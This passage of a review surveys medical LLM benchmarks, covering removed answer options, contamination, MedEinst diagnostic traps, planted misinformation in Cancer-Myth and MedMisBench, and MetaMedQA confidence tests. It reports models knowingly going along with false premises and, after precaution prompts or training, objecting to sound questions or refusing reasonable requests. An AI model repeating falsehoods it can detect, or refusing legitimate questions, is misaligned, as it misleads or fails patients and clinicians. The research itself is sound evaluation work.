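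The main results of the 2026 repeat also come from prompts that forced each model to answer in a single token, with no room for reasoning. When GPT-5.2 was asked to reason step by step, its score fell 11.5 points on ordinary MedQA questions with three wrong options, a result unusual enough to raise doubts about the prompt. The repeat therefore doesn't show how well a reasoning model from that year does when it has time to think. The best evidence on that still comes from DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both long superseded. No results with this swap are known for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna.

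### Memorized exam questions

Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, could also cause these drops. MedQA has been public since 2020, and a model that had memorized a question with its answer could not rely on that memory once the answer was removed.

Nananukul and Kejriwal's reconstruction test gives some support to this. The advantage on questions that a model could reconstruct from their options grew from 7 to 14.5 points when the model had to answer without the options (62.9% against 48.4%). Part of the difference may again be due to those questions being easier.

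Other results from the same study suggest that memory of specific questions contributes little to the scores. On a measure that gives extra weight to rare words, the successful reconstructions shared only 18.5% of their words with the originals, while the failed ones shared 10.9%. The models produced the gist of a question, which a well-informed reader could sometimes infer from four distinctive answer options. For every model, the largest group of questions was the ones it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct. When only the larger of a company's two models answered a question correctly, that model reconstructed the question less often than usual.

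Faulty answer keys offer another check for memorization, because a model that had memorized a key would repeat its mistakes. All twelve models missed 107 questions across four collections, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the keys, and it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. This sample includes only questions that every model missed, so it can't rule out memorized keys elsewhere. But it suggests that when a dozen models confidently agree on an exam answer that is marked wrong, the exam may be at fault.

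The results on the *JAMA* cases are also evidence against contamination as the main cause of the drops. Full access to these cases may require a subscription, so they are less likely than MedQA to be widely available online. Yet with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 lost 28 points on them when the right answer was removed (from 78.5% to 50.7%), compared with 18 on MedQA. If memorized questions were the main problem, one would expect a larger drop on MedQA. However, the *JAMA* cases are harder, which could hide a smaller effect of memorization.

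Contamination looks more plausible for questions with pictures. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (September 2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues removed the images from 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without, where guessing would give 20%. Without the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also scored about 37%, while GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often declined to choose.

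The prompt told the models to reply with an option and nothing else, so the guessing isn't evidence of overconfidence. GPT-4o's refusals were arguably the better response, but they went against the instructions. To find out how the other models beat chance without the image, when the text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?", Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5 fell to 20.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 17.1%, which is what guessing would give. With the image restored, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%, since unrelated options are easy to rule out when the image is available.

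The clue must therefore have been in the original set of options. The models may have seen those five diagnoses together during training, along with the answer. Or any good test-taker may be able to infer the answer from the options, for example because the question's author chose incorrect options that resemble the correct one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Gu and colleagues also shuffled the options. GPT-5's score without images fell to 32.0%, but that is a difference of ten questions, and o4-mini's score didn't change.

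### How MedEinst works

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes the patient's case instead of the answer list. The benchmark came out in January 2026 and appeared in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair consists of a control case and a "trap" case that differs in one finding and should therefore get a different diagnosis. The group defines a model as showing the Einstellung effect if it gives the control's diagnosis for the trap case.

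In one pair, a 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden, knife-like chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in deeply. He is short of breath, his heart is racing and his oxygen is low. Someone in his family has had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In the control case, he has had one himself, and the correct answer is another pneumothorax. In the trap case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg), and the correct answer is a pulmonary embolism (a clot that has travelled to the lungs). The model in this example answered pneumothorax both times.

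To build the pairs, Chen and colleagues started with DDXPlus, a public collection of computer-generated patient records in which each patient has a list of possible diagnoses with probabilities. The steps were:

1. Keep only patients whose correct diagnosis and strongest competitor differ in probability by less than 0.5%.
2. Have an LLM turn the record into a first-person account.
3. Have an LLM find the one phrase that best supports the correct diagnosis over its competitor, and replace it with a finding typical of the competitor.
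4. Show the result to three LLM judges, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and keep the pair if at least two accept the new diagnosis.

Four physicians then examined 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% to be sound. LLMs wrote the cases from scratch, so memorized exam questions can't explain errors on them.

The main measure is the bias trap rate. It counts only the pairs in which the model got the control right, and asks how often it then gave the same diagnosis to the trap:

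$$\text{bias trap rate} = \frac{\text{control right, trap given the control's diagnosis}}{\text{control right}}$$

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.30% of the controls correctly, or about 2,923 of the 5,383. Its bias trap rate was 51.87%, meaning it kept the old diagnosis in about 1,516 of those pairs. It got both cases right in 15.78% of all pairs, or about 849. That leaves about 558 pairs in which it dropped the old diagnosis but gave a different wrong one.

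Chen and colleagues tested 15 LLMs and two systems in which several copies of a model debate a case. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The table shows some of the results. Outcomes on the trap cases are shares of the pairs in which the model got the control right. The last row shows ECR-Agent, which the group built as a remedy.

| System | Controls right | Kept old diagnosis (bias trap rate) | Switched correctly | Third diagnosis |
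|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 36.7% | 21.4% | 41.8% |
| ECR-Agent (Qwen3-32B) | 69.5% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |

Every model did poorly. A program that narrowed each case to the two closely matched diagnoses and then picked one at random would get half the controls right, have a bias trap rate of 50%, and get both cases right in 25% of pairs. No LLM got both cases right in more than 16% of pairs. Matching the program isn't trivial, though, because narrowing the choice to two takes medical knowledge.

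### What ECR-Agent gained

ECR-Agent (short for Evidence-based Causal Reasoning Agent) makes a model check its first impression against the evidence. It first has the model propose five diagnoses and, separately, list the patient's findings without reference to any diagnosis, marking each as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches medical databases for features that distinguish the five candidates and links them to the findings in a graph. For each candidate it also works out what the patient should have if that diagnosis were true, and records anything missing. The score of a diagnosis $d$ is

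$$S(d) = w_m N_{\text{match}}(d) - w_c N_{\text{conflict}}(d) - w_s N_{\text{missing}}(d)$$

where each $N$ counts the findings of one type and each $w$ is a weight. The model makes its final choice using this graph, its first impression and similar cases it has seen before.

Those earlier cases come from a training stage, in which the system worked through 853 cases made the same way as the test cases. GPT-5 corrected it up to three times per case, and the system stored the reasoning that led to right answers.

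With all this, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the controls rose from 40.3% to 69.5%, and the share of pairs where it got both cases right rose from 11.9% to 24.2%. Its bias trap rate fell from 43.5% to 33.8%. Most of the improvement was in ordinary diagnosis rather than flexibility. Among pairs where it got the control right, the share of traps it solved rose only from 29.5% to 34.8%. Nearly half of the reduction in the bias trap rate came from traps where it switched to a third diagnosis that was also wrong. Because it got so many more controls right, it kept the old diagnosis in more pairs than before, about 1,260 compared with 940.

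When Chen and colleagues ran the system without the stored cases, it got 55.5% of the controls right and solved 35.9% of the corresponding traps, slightly more than the full version. The checking procedure therefore seems to account for any flexibility the system gained, while practice on similar cases mainly raised its general accuracy on this dataset. The other models had no such practice, so the comparison with GPT-5 isn't fair. A fairer test would give GPT-5 the same 853 cases or run ECR-Agent on patients from a different source.

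The worked example gives another reason for caution. ECR-Agent's summary of the evidence on the young man lists his earlier blood clot as ruling out a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), although a person who has had a clot can still have one. The system reached the official answer partly by using a rule that would be dangerous in a hospital.

### Edits that should change nothing

A model could also fail edited cases because any change to the text, even an irrelevant one, makes it less accurate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, tested this with edits that should not change the diagnosis. They removed the answer options from 512 MedQA diagnostic cases and scattered ten medically irrelevant sentences through each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the sentences, and a clinician who checked the additions to 51 cases found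 none that should affect the diagnosis.

Of the nine open models, Llama 3.1 8B was the worst affected, with accuracy falling from 38.9% to 29.5%. A single irrelevant sentence lowered it to 35.4%. When Cai and colleagues replaced the ten sentences with blank space of the same length, accuracy didn't fall, so the drop came from the sentences' content rather than the text's length. Scattering the ten sentences reduced accuracy more than putting them in one block (32.9%), perhaps because a model can more easily ignore a whole irrelevant passage. Larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost relatively little accuracy.

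The failures of large models on MedEinst are therefore unlikely to come from general fragility. MedEinst penalizes a model for giving little weight to a single sentence that doesn't fit the overall picture, while the test with red herrings rewards it. A good diagnostician can do well on both, because the right response depends on what the sentence means. But a model that simply followed the overall picture more firmly as it grew stronger would improve on the cases with red herrings and get worse on MedEinst. No one seems to have run both tests on the same recent models, which would be an easy way to check whether this is happening.

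### Are stronger models trapped more often?

Chen and colleagues sum up their finding as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". On MedEinst, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best control-case scores of all the LLMs, but their bias trap rates were above 50%. The second mARC-QA study, published in the same month, gave contrary evidence, as four strong reasoning models roughly matched the physicians. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the four, yet it had the highest bias trap rate of any general-purpose model on MedEinst.

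Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. The bias trap rate counts a wrong answer only if it repeats the control's diagnosis, so a model can lower its rate by giving a different wrong answer. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has the lowest rate of the 15 LLMs, at 36.7%, but it solved only 21.4% of the traps whose controls it got right, while GPT-5 solved 29.1%. Lingshu-7B's rate is low because 41.8% of its answers went to a third diagnosis. In the published scores for the 15 LLMs, accuracy on the controls has a correlation of about 0.5 with the bias trap rate and about 0.4 with the share of traps solved. Stronger models kept the old diagnosis somewhat more often and also found the new one somewhat more often, but with only 15 models, neither relationship is reliable. Chen and colleagues report no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness.

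The same problem affects other measures of this kind. Gu and colleagues selected 40 questions and replaced each image with one that fits a different option, which changed the right answer but left the text the same. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. GPT-5 still answered more of the altered questions correctly, although GPT-4o looks more robust when judged by the change in accuracy, partly because its lower starting score left less room to fall.

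A more basic concern is that MedEinst keeps only patients whose two leading diagnoses are almost equally probable. A test of Einstellung needs a familiar problem that the solver handles easily, then one where the habit fails. Luchins's solvers had mastered the method before they met the puzzle where it failed, and the models in the study by Bedi and colleagues started at 81% accuracy or more. On MedEinst, the best LLM got just 54% of the controls right, so many of the correct answers may have been luck in choosing between two close options. A model with a slight, fixed preference for pneumothorax over pulmonary embolism would get the young man's control right and his trap wrong without any fixation.

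None of MedEinst's three measures includes the pairs in which a model misses the control but solves the trap. If such pairs were rare, the evidence that the traps really mislead models would be much stronger, but if they were about as common as pairs with the opposite result, the models would merely be bad at telling similar diseases apart.

The edits also may not always be decisive. In the Nobrain question of mARC-QA, the odd feature makes a brain bleed impossible. By contrast, an earlier clot only makes a pulmonary embolism more likely, and a young smoker with sudden chest pain and a family history of pneumothorax might well still have a collapsed lung. A physician would order a scan and keep both possibilities open. The LLM judges had to assess whether the new diagnosis was "plausible and likely", which is a lower bar than whether it was now more likely than the old one. The procedure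 also has no step for recalculating the probabilities after the edit.

All three judges were models that also took the test. This is not ideal, but it probably doesn't explain the high bias trap rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since a model is more likely to approve cases it would get right. The greater risk is that the three share a misconception and approve bad pairs. The physicians' review makes that less likely, though they too were judging whether a given diagnosis was appropriate. Agreeing that an embolism is a fair answer is much easier than naming it unprompted. No physician diagnosed the cases without seeing the answer, so they might have solved nearly all the traps or done little better than GPT-5.

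mARC-QA also differs from MedEinst in offering the option to seek more information, which may reward a cautious model. MedEinst requires an immediate diagnosis. Shidara and colleagues ran every reasoning model at its highest effort setting, whereas Chen and colleagues gave models a general instruction to reason step by step. In more than a third of the GPT-5 errors they examined, the reasoning never mentioned the finding that had changed, and more effort might have caught some of those errors.

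The results give little reason to think models become more prone to fixation as they improve. GPT-5 was the best of the 15 LLMs on the fairer measure, which counts pairs with both cases right. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception, because it solved only a fifth of its traps, and neither the choice of measure nor its level of skill explains that. The mARC-QA results are at least as open to doubt, since they come from 100 public questions and five physicians. Still, it seems safe to say that the best models of 2025 often failed to revise a close diagnosis when one important finding changed, and that their success on mARC-QA, where they could choose from a list, did not carry over to this task.

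## False information planted in the case

MedEinst's trap cases are unusual but truthful, so a model can solve them by giving every detail its proper weight. Other researchers have planted false information in their cases. A model should then notice the falsehood and say so, and it will go wrong if it relies on everything in the text. Exam questions offer no practice at this, because an examinee can safely assume that every test result in a vignette is real. That assumption often fails in a clinic, because patients misremember what a doctor told them and notes contain mistakes.

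### Invented tests, signs and diseases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, gave six models 300 simulated cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Physicians had checked the cases, which came in short and long versions with the same medical content. The invented details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. The team counted a reply as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what a high neurostatin level means.

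Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% and averaged 66% under default settings. GPT-4o did best, with 53%. A warning prompt lowered its rate to 23%, so the range apparently excludes replies to that prompt. Short cases produced slightly more hallucinations than long ones, perhaps because the false information makes up more of a short case.

Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, though it should have helped if the models had elaborated on the invented details because of random variation in their output. In many of these cases, treating the invented detail as real was probably the most likely response, so repeating the question might not have exposed the error.

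Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* quotes one of the researchers, who says a misleading phrase can prompt "a confident yet entirely wrong answer". However, the rates measure elaboration rather than any of the three kinds of confidence, so a reply that elaborated on the spiral sign in a hesitant tone would still count.

The rates also give all elaborations equal weight. A reply that briefly mentions an invented sign but recommends the right scan does less harm than one that bases treatment on the sign. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) make a similar point about orthodontic advice in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, which tested such advice partly with 45 items about things that don't exist. A made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol count equally in a hallucination rate, but they would lead a clinician who relied on them to act very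 differently.

### What one warning changed

The warning prompt, which HealthDay describes as a one-line caution, lowered the average rate across the six models from 66% to 44%. A follow-up the same year, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-5 by default adopted or elaborated on the false information in 65% of runs, a worse result than GPT-4o's. A single warning prompt lowered GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, or 23 of 300 cases.

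The warning gave GPT-5 no medical facts, yet with it the model avoided the invented detail in 92% of cases, so missing knowledge can't explain most of the 65%. GPT-5 seems to have been able to detect that the term was doubtful, but by default it didn't use that ability. This default isn't surprising, because developers train the model to be helpful and its users rarely invent blood tests. GPT-5 may also follow instructions more closely than GPT-4o does, which would make it both more likely to work with a case as written and more responsive to a warning.

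But general suspicion could produce the same drop. Every case contained an invention, so a model that refused to discuss any unfamiliar term, real or not, would have scored a perfect 0%. The published rates don't show how often the warned models objected to genuine details. Researchers could test this by giving each invention a real but uncommon counterpart. For serum neurostatin, this might be neuron-specific enolase, a genuine blood test. A model that can tell the difference would question the invented test and use the real one, while a merely suspicious model would question both.

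Medicine has many rare terms, and new tests appear after a model's training ends. A physician who mentions a rare or new test needs a response that flags the name as unfamiliar without claiming that the test doesn't exist.

### Questions built on a patient's mistake

*Cancer-Myth*, a set of 585 questions from fictional cancer patients and their relatives, includes a check for needless objections. In one question, the writer's 70-year-old mother has just learned that she has lymphoma. Her companions have told her that nobody will treat it because it is advanced, and the writer asks what to expect. A typical reply described palliative care and hospice. It should have pointed out that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it.

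A smaller study prompted *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In the smaller study, three cancer physicians rated answers to 25 real questions from a support charity's website without knowing who had written each answer. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, and the charity's social workers averaged 3.20. But the physicians noticed that when a question contained a mistake, the models often answered it without correcting the mistake.

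To get enough examples, the team collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and had an LLM write patient questions that assumed a myth was true. The same LLM then answered each question, GPT-4o judged whether the answer corrected the myth, and the team kept the questions whose answers did not. The team ran this process once each with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and physicians then reviewed 888 of the resulting questions. They accepted 585, rejected 153 because the proposed correction was unsound, and found no false assumption in the other 150.

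GPT-5 did best of the 17 models tested, fully correcting the false assumption in 42.1% of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0% and GPT-4o in 5.8%. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

Because of how the team chose the questions, these figures don't show how often a real patient's mistake would go uncorrected. GPT-4o's score is so low partly because about half of the candidate questions were ones it had already failed. The questions weren't chosen to be hard for GPT-5, but questions that three earlier models failed are likely to be harder than average for it too.

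Some of the items are also debatable. In one, a family plans regular whole-body skin checks for a brother with melanoma and asks how often to book them. A reply scores only if it mentions that melanoma can also develop in the eyes or inside the body. This is useful to know, but the question doesn't assume otherwise, and a reply that only recommended an interval would seem reasonable. The physicians confirmed that the questions contained false assumptions but didn't answer the questions themselves, so there is no human score for comparison.

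A wrong answer to the lymphoma question is much harder to excuse. A patient who believes that no treatment exists may never ask for it, and a sympathetic reply about hospice care makes the patient even less likely to ask. All the models did poorly on questions with the false premise that there was no treatment or that a side effect was inevitable. GPT-5's advantage came mostly from other categories, such as symptoms attributed to the wrong cause.

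### The cost of suspicion

Zhu and colleagues used the 150 questions without a false assumption to measure needless objections. They had a program write and refine a precautionary prompt and compared each model's accuracy with and without the prompt.

| Model and prompt | False assumption corrected | Sound question left alone | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 12% | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, with precaution | 68% | 59% | 63% |
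| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain | 41% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with precaution | 88% | 68% | 85% |

(The paper's abstract gives 80% for corrections and 41% for needless objections. The second figure matches GPT-4o in this table, and the first matches neither model.)

The precaution more than doubled Gemini's corrections, but it also raised its needless objections from 4% to 32%. The 32% is probably higher than the rate for ordinary questions, because the 150 sound questions were ones that LLMs had wrongly flagged while the set was being built. Still, a seven-point drop on MedQA shows that the precaution also hurt performance on ordinary questions. The effect was more extreme when a cautious "monitor" was added to a system in which several copies of GPT-4o discuss a case: corrections rose from 2% to 81%, and the share of sound questions left alone fell from 90% to 35%.

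Whether such a prompt is worthwhile depends on how many questions contain a false assumption. If the share is $p$ and both errors count equally, Gemini's overall accuracy is

$$0.41p + 0.96(1-p) \ \text{(plain)} \qquad 0.88p + 0.68(1-p) \ \text{(with precaution)}$$

The plain and precautionary prompts are equally accurate when about 37% of questions contain false assumptions, and the plain prompt does better when the share is lower. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, classified 100 real questions to chatbots and found false assumptions in about 13%. At that rate, the plain prompt would be right 89% of the time and the precautionary one 71%.

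With a share of 13%, the precaution is still worthwhile if a missed falsehood does more than about four times the harm of a needless objection. The ratio is surely higher than four for the mother with lymphoma, but it may be lower for many questions about diet or recovery times. Health questions may also contain more mistakes than chat in general. In *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and Wong (2026) found incorrect assumptions in a considerable portion of the patient questions they collected.

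Wang and colleagues also looked at why the trade-off occurs. They tried many methods of catching false assumptions on Cancer-Myth and three general question sets. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false assumptions also objected to more true ones. In a separate test, they gave models the assumptions from Cancer-Myth on their own and asked whether each was true. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false assumptions but also 78 of 116 true ones. When it reasoned first, it rejected 98 of the false ones and 91 of the true ones.

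A model can therefore reject nearly every falsehood while being poor at telling truth from falsehood, so GPT-5's 7.67% may not show that it can tell them apart. The comparison is inexact because judging whether surgery is the only option for a certain cancer takes more knowledge than noticing that a test has an unfamiliar name. Members of the research group, not physicians, wrote the true assumptions, which came from the same 150 misleading questions. On a general set made from an encyclopedic database, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92% of the false assumptions and only 26% of the true ones.

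### False rules and official-looking sources

Ignoring an invented blood test often does no harm, because the rest of the case still points to the right answer. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, June 2026) instead tests false claims that support a specific wrong answer. It uses 10,932 questions from five existing medical and academic collections, including MedQA, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote a false statement for each wrong option. In one example, the added text presents a made-up threshold as official guidance on managing melanoma, and the model switches from the right treatment to the one that the threshold supports.

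Zhou and colleagues tested 11 model configurations on each question with and without a false statement planted in the case. The false statement lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%, and 51.5% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The group calls a model's ability to keep its right answers "epistemic resilience".

Some answers would change between two runs anyway, but random changes would be spread over all the wrong options. Of the 51.5 percentage points, 45.4 were switches to the option that the false statement supported, so the models were responding to that statement.

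When the prompt instead contained a true statement for the right option and false ones for all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. Models changed 18.7% of their right answers to wrong ones, but the true statements offset this by helping them answer questions they had originally missed. A false claim does much more damage on its own than among several that contradict each other, and a patient or hospital note often supplies only one.

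A false claim's success depended on its type and its stated source. Made-up exceptions to a rule overturned 64.1% of right answers and made-up thresholds 60.9%, while irrelevant but eye-catching details overturned only 20.9%. Claims in the form of a guideline or discharge note succeeded 69.5% of the time, plain statements with no source 65.2%, and claims attributed to the patient 18.5%. An official label thus added about four points. Zhou and colleagues emphasize the power of official sources, but the models' discounting of patients' claims had a larger effect.

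*Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (2026), a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, had similar results. Omar, Sorin and other members of the group behind the invented-detail cases added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One was that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus should "drink cold milk", according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). The team also used health myths from social media and 300 simulated cases, and reworded claims to include common logical fallacies. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that false advice in discharge notes misled models more often than mistakes in social media posts. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*.

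(Accounts of the study's size differ. Reuters reports 20 models, and HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* adds that they received more than 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* puts it at nine models and over a million prompts.)

The comparison between notes and social media confounds the source of a claim with its content. Myths that circulate on social media have often been corrected publicly, and models may have seen those corrections in training, but no corrections exist for recommendations that the researchers made up. MedMisBench gives better evidence about the effect of the source because it assigned sources to its claims at random, and the pattern held when Zhou and colleagues reassigned the sources on a subset.

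Some deference to an official source is also sensible, because guidelines change after a model's training ends and hospitals have local rules. A model that ignored all added text would keep every right answer on MedMisBench but be useless to a physician who told it about a real exception. The benchmark never adds only a true and relevant statement, so it can't show whether the models that resisted best would also ignore good information. Still, it is troubling that a single false sentence overturned 46.4% of right answers even on the easier questions from MedQA, which models usually answer correctly.

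More reasoning didn't reliably help. The table shows the share of right answers that became wrong when the case included one false statement, at two settings of reasoning effort.

| Model | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.5% | 54.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on the original questions (83.5% at high effort) but was the most easily misled of these four. With more reasoning, Flash-Lite got better at the original questions but became much easier to mislead. Other researchers have since used MedMisBench to study what happens inside a model when false information misleads it.

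Warning the three models that Zhou and colleagues tried that the added context might be false or misleading reduced the share of overturned answers by only 10 to 14 points, far less than the 57-point drop for GPT-5 on invented details. The two results come from different models and prompts, but also from different tasks. A model can ignore an invented detail such as serum neurostatin, but rejecting a false threshold requires fairly certain knowledge of the true one. A search tool had a much larger effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro, cutting its share of overturned answers on the hardest of the five collections from 81.5% to 16.1%. This suggests that part of the problem there was missing or uncertain knowledge.

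Fourteen clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 replies that three strong models gave to questions with a planted false claim, and rated their potential for harm. They judged 34 replies (38.2%) to be wrong, influenced by the false claim and potentially seriously harmful. Another 41 were wrong but had less potential for harm, so 84% were wrong in total, which is higher than even Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate on the benchmark. Failures therefore seem to be overrepresented in the sample, although Zhou and colleagues matched it to the benchmark's mix of question sources and false claims, and the 38.2% may overstate the rate of dangerous answers under misleading context. The same panel also checked the questions and found that the original answer clearly remained right after the false claim was added in 84.3% of them, so some of the "overturned" answers may have been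 defensible.

### Believing a falsehood and going along with it

A model that repeats a falsehood may lack information that contradicts it, or it may give the correct fact when asked directly and still write as if the falsehood were true. A reference source helps mainly in the first case, while the second calls for different instructions or training.

The clearest evidence that models go along with false information comes from a study of drug names. A patient who doesn't know that acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug might ask a chatbot to explain why one is safer than the other. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests like this about 50 drugs. The same models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly in earlier work. Yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama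 3 70B resisted most often but rejected fewer than half.

Telling the models that they were allowed to refuse raised rejections to 31 of 50 for GPT-4o and 32 for GPT-4. When the prompt also reminded them to recall the relevant facts, both models rejected 47 requests and gave the right reason, so they already had the knowledge and two added sentences were enough to make them use it. With both hints, however, Llama 3 8B rejected 33 of the 50 requests without correctly explaining why, so its improvement looks more like a greater tendency to refuse than better reasoning.

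Chen, Gao and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of illogical requests paired with clear rejections. On requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, GPT-4o mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and 79% of its replies gave the right reason. The improvement carried over to requests about singers, writers and place names, and scores on general knowledge tests barely changed. However, the trained GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama 3 8B with only 12. The group concludes that the training didn't make the models refuse too much, but refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests is a considerable drawback, even if 20 requests are too few to give a precise rate.

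All five models are obsolete and none was a reasoning model, so the figures don't describe current models. The study's design is still the most useful here for separating the two causes, because it tests a model's knowledge separately from its response to the misleading request.

MedMisBench only partly tests whether a model had the information to reject a planted claim. A right answer to the original question shows that the model could reach that answer, though sometimes by guessing. It doesn't show that the model had any information against the particular exception or threshold that Zhou and colleagues made up. A model that switches its answer may be accepting a claim it would reject if asked about it directly, or it may be treating the claim as new information. Asking about the claim alone, in a fresh conversation, would help to distinguish these two cases.

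The invented-detail cases also don't include a question that checks directly whether the model knows the detail is fake, although "Is there a blood test called serum neurostatin?" would be easy to add. GPT-5's response to the warning suggests that it was going along with the invented details, but this evidence is indirect. For Cancer-Myth, the true-or-false test by Wang and colleagues comes close to a direct check, but the result is hard to use because Gemini 3 Flash tends to answer "false".

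Multiple-choice tests also don't measure whether the model points out the mistake. A model can ignore a patient's false claim and pick the right option without correcting the patient. This may be why claims attributed to patients had little effect on models' answers in MedMisBench, while most patients' mistakes in Cancer-Myth went uncorrected. The lymphoma question doesn't ask whether treatment exists, so a model can answer it fully without contradicting the companions.

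*SPINE* (2026) tests how models respond when a user keeps insisting on a false claim. It uses general questions, but its scoring separates these outcomes more finely than Cancer-Myth's does. A judge model records whether a reply asserts the falsehood in its own voice, without conditions, and separately whether the correct fact still appears anywhere in it. A reply about hospice care that never mentions treatment would omit the correct fact without necessarily asserting the false one. Cancer-Myth gives its lowest score to any reply that fails to acknowledge the mistake, whether it states that the lymphoma is untreatable or only omits the possibility of treatment.

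## Whether confidence falls when the answer is wrong

A wrong answer does less harm if the model gives it with low confidence, because a clinician then has a reason to check. The tests with planted falsehoods mostly recorded a model's answer but not its confidence. Other researchers have asked models to state their confidence or included "I don't know" as an option. By these measures, recent models separate their right answers from their wrong ones better than 2024 models did, but they still state a confidence of 90% or more for many of their wrong answers.

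### Questions that nobody can answer

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaMedQA, a test of whether models' responses reflect the limits of their knowledge. Its 1,373 questions, most of them from MedQA, each offer four ordinary answers plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". For 1,096 questions, one of the ordinary answers is right. Another 115 have no right answer among the four, much like the edited questions of Bedi and colleagues, so "None of the above" is correct. The other 162 are unanswerable. Sixty-two of them are malformed exam questions, some of which refer to a missing picture, and 100 are about the Glianorex, a fictional organ.

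The group scored twelve models on how often they chose "None of the above" when it was correct (missing-answer recall), how often they chose "I don't know" when it was correct (unknown recall), and whether they were more accurate when more confident. All twelve had serious weaknesses and gave confident answers even when the right option was absent. GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for only 3.7% of the unanswerable questions (6 of 162). Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) report in *Jev in Medicine* that it did so for 44.4% to 51.8% when the prompt warned that such questions might appear.

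One of the questions asks who is most likely to have "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder". Of the four people listed, only the first has both a strong family history of the disorder and a known gene variant. GPT-4o chose him, as would a sensible examinee forced to guess what the author had in mind. The question refers to risk factors "as described", although it contains no description. A wrong answer here may therefore reflect an exam habit as much as a false belief about anatomy.

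In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) put this question to GPT-4o in July 2025 and followed its answer with the one in the title. The model then described the disorder as apparently hypothetical or fictional. It did the same with a disorder that Hills had just made up, and more than ten repetitions gave similar results. GPT-4o could therefore identify the disorder as absent from the medical literature, but it did so only after the follow-up, which a user would have to think to ask. Hills didn't try the follow-up on correct answers about real diseases, so the demonstration doesn't show how often it would make a model doubt them.

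### Two newer models, two very different results

Two groups ran MetaMedQA on newer models in 2026. Ahmad Nazzal tested GPT-5.5 and the small model GPT-4.1 nano in *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, published in May. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested GPT-6 Sol on September 26 and 27. The May study's figures for answerable questions are calculated from its overall accuracy and the two recall rates.

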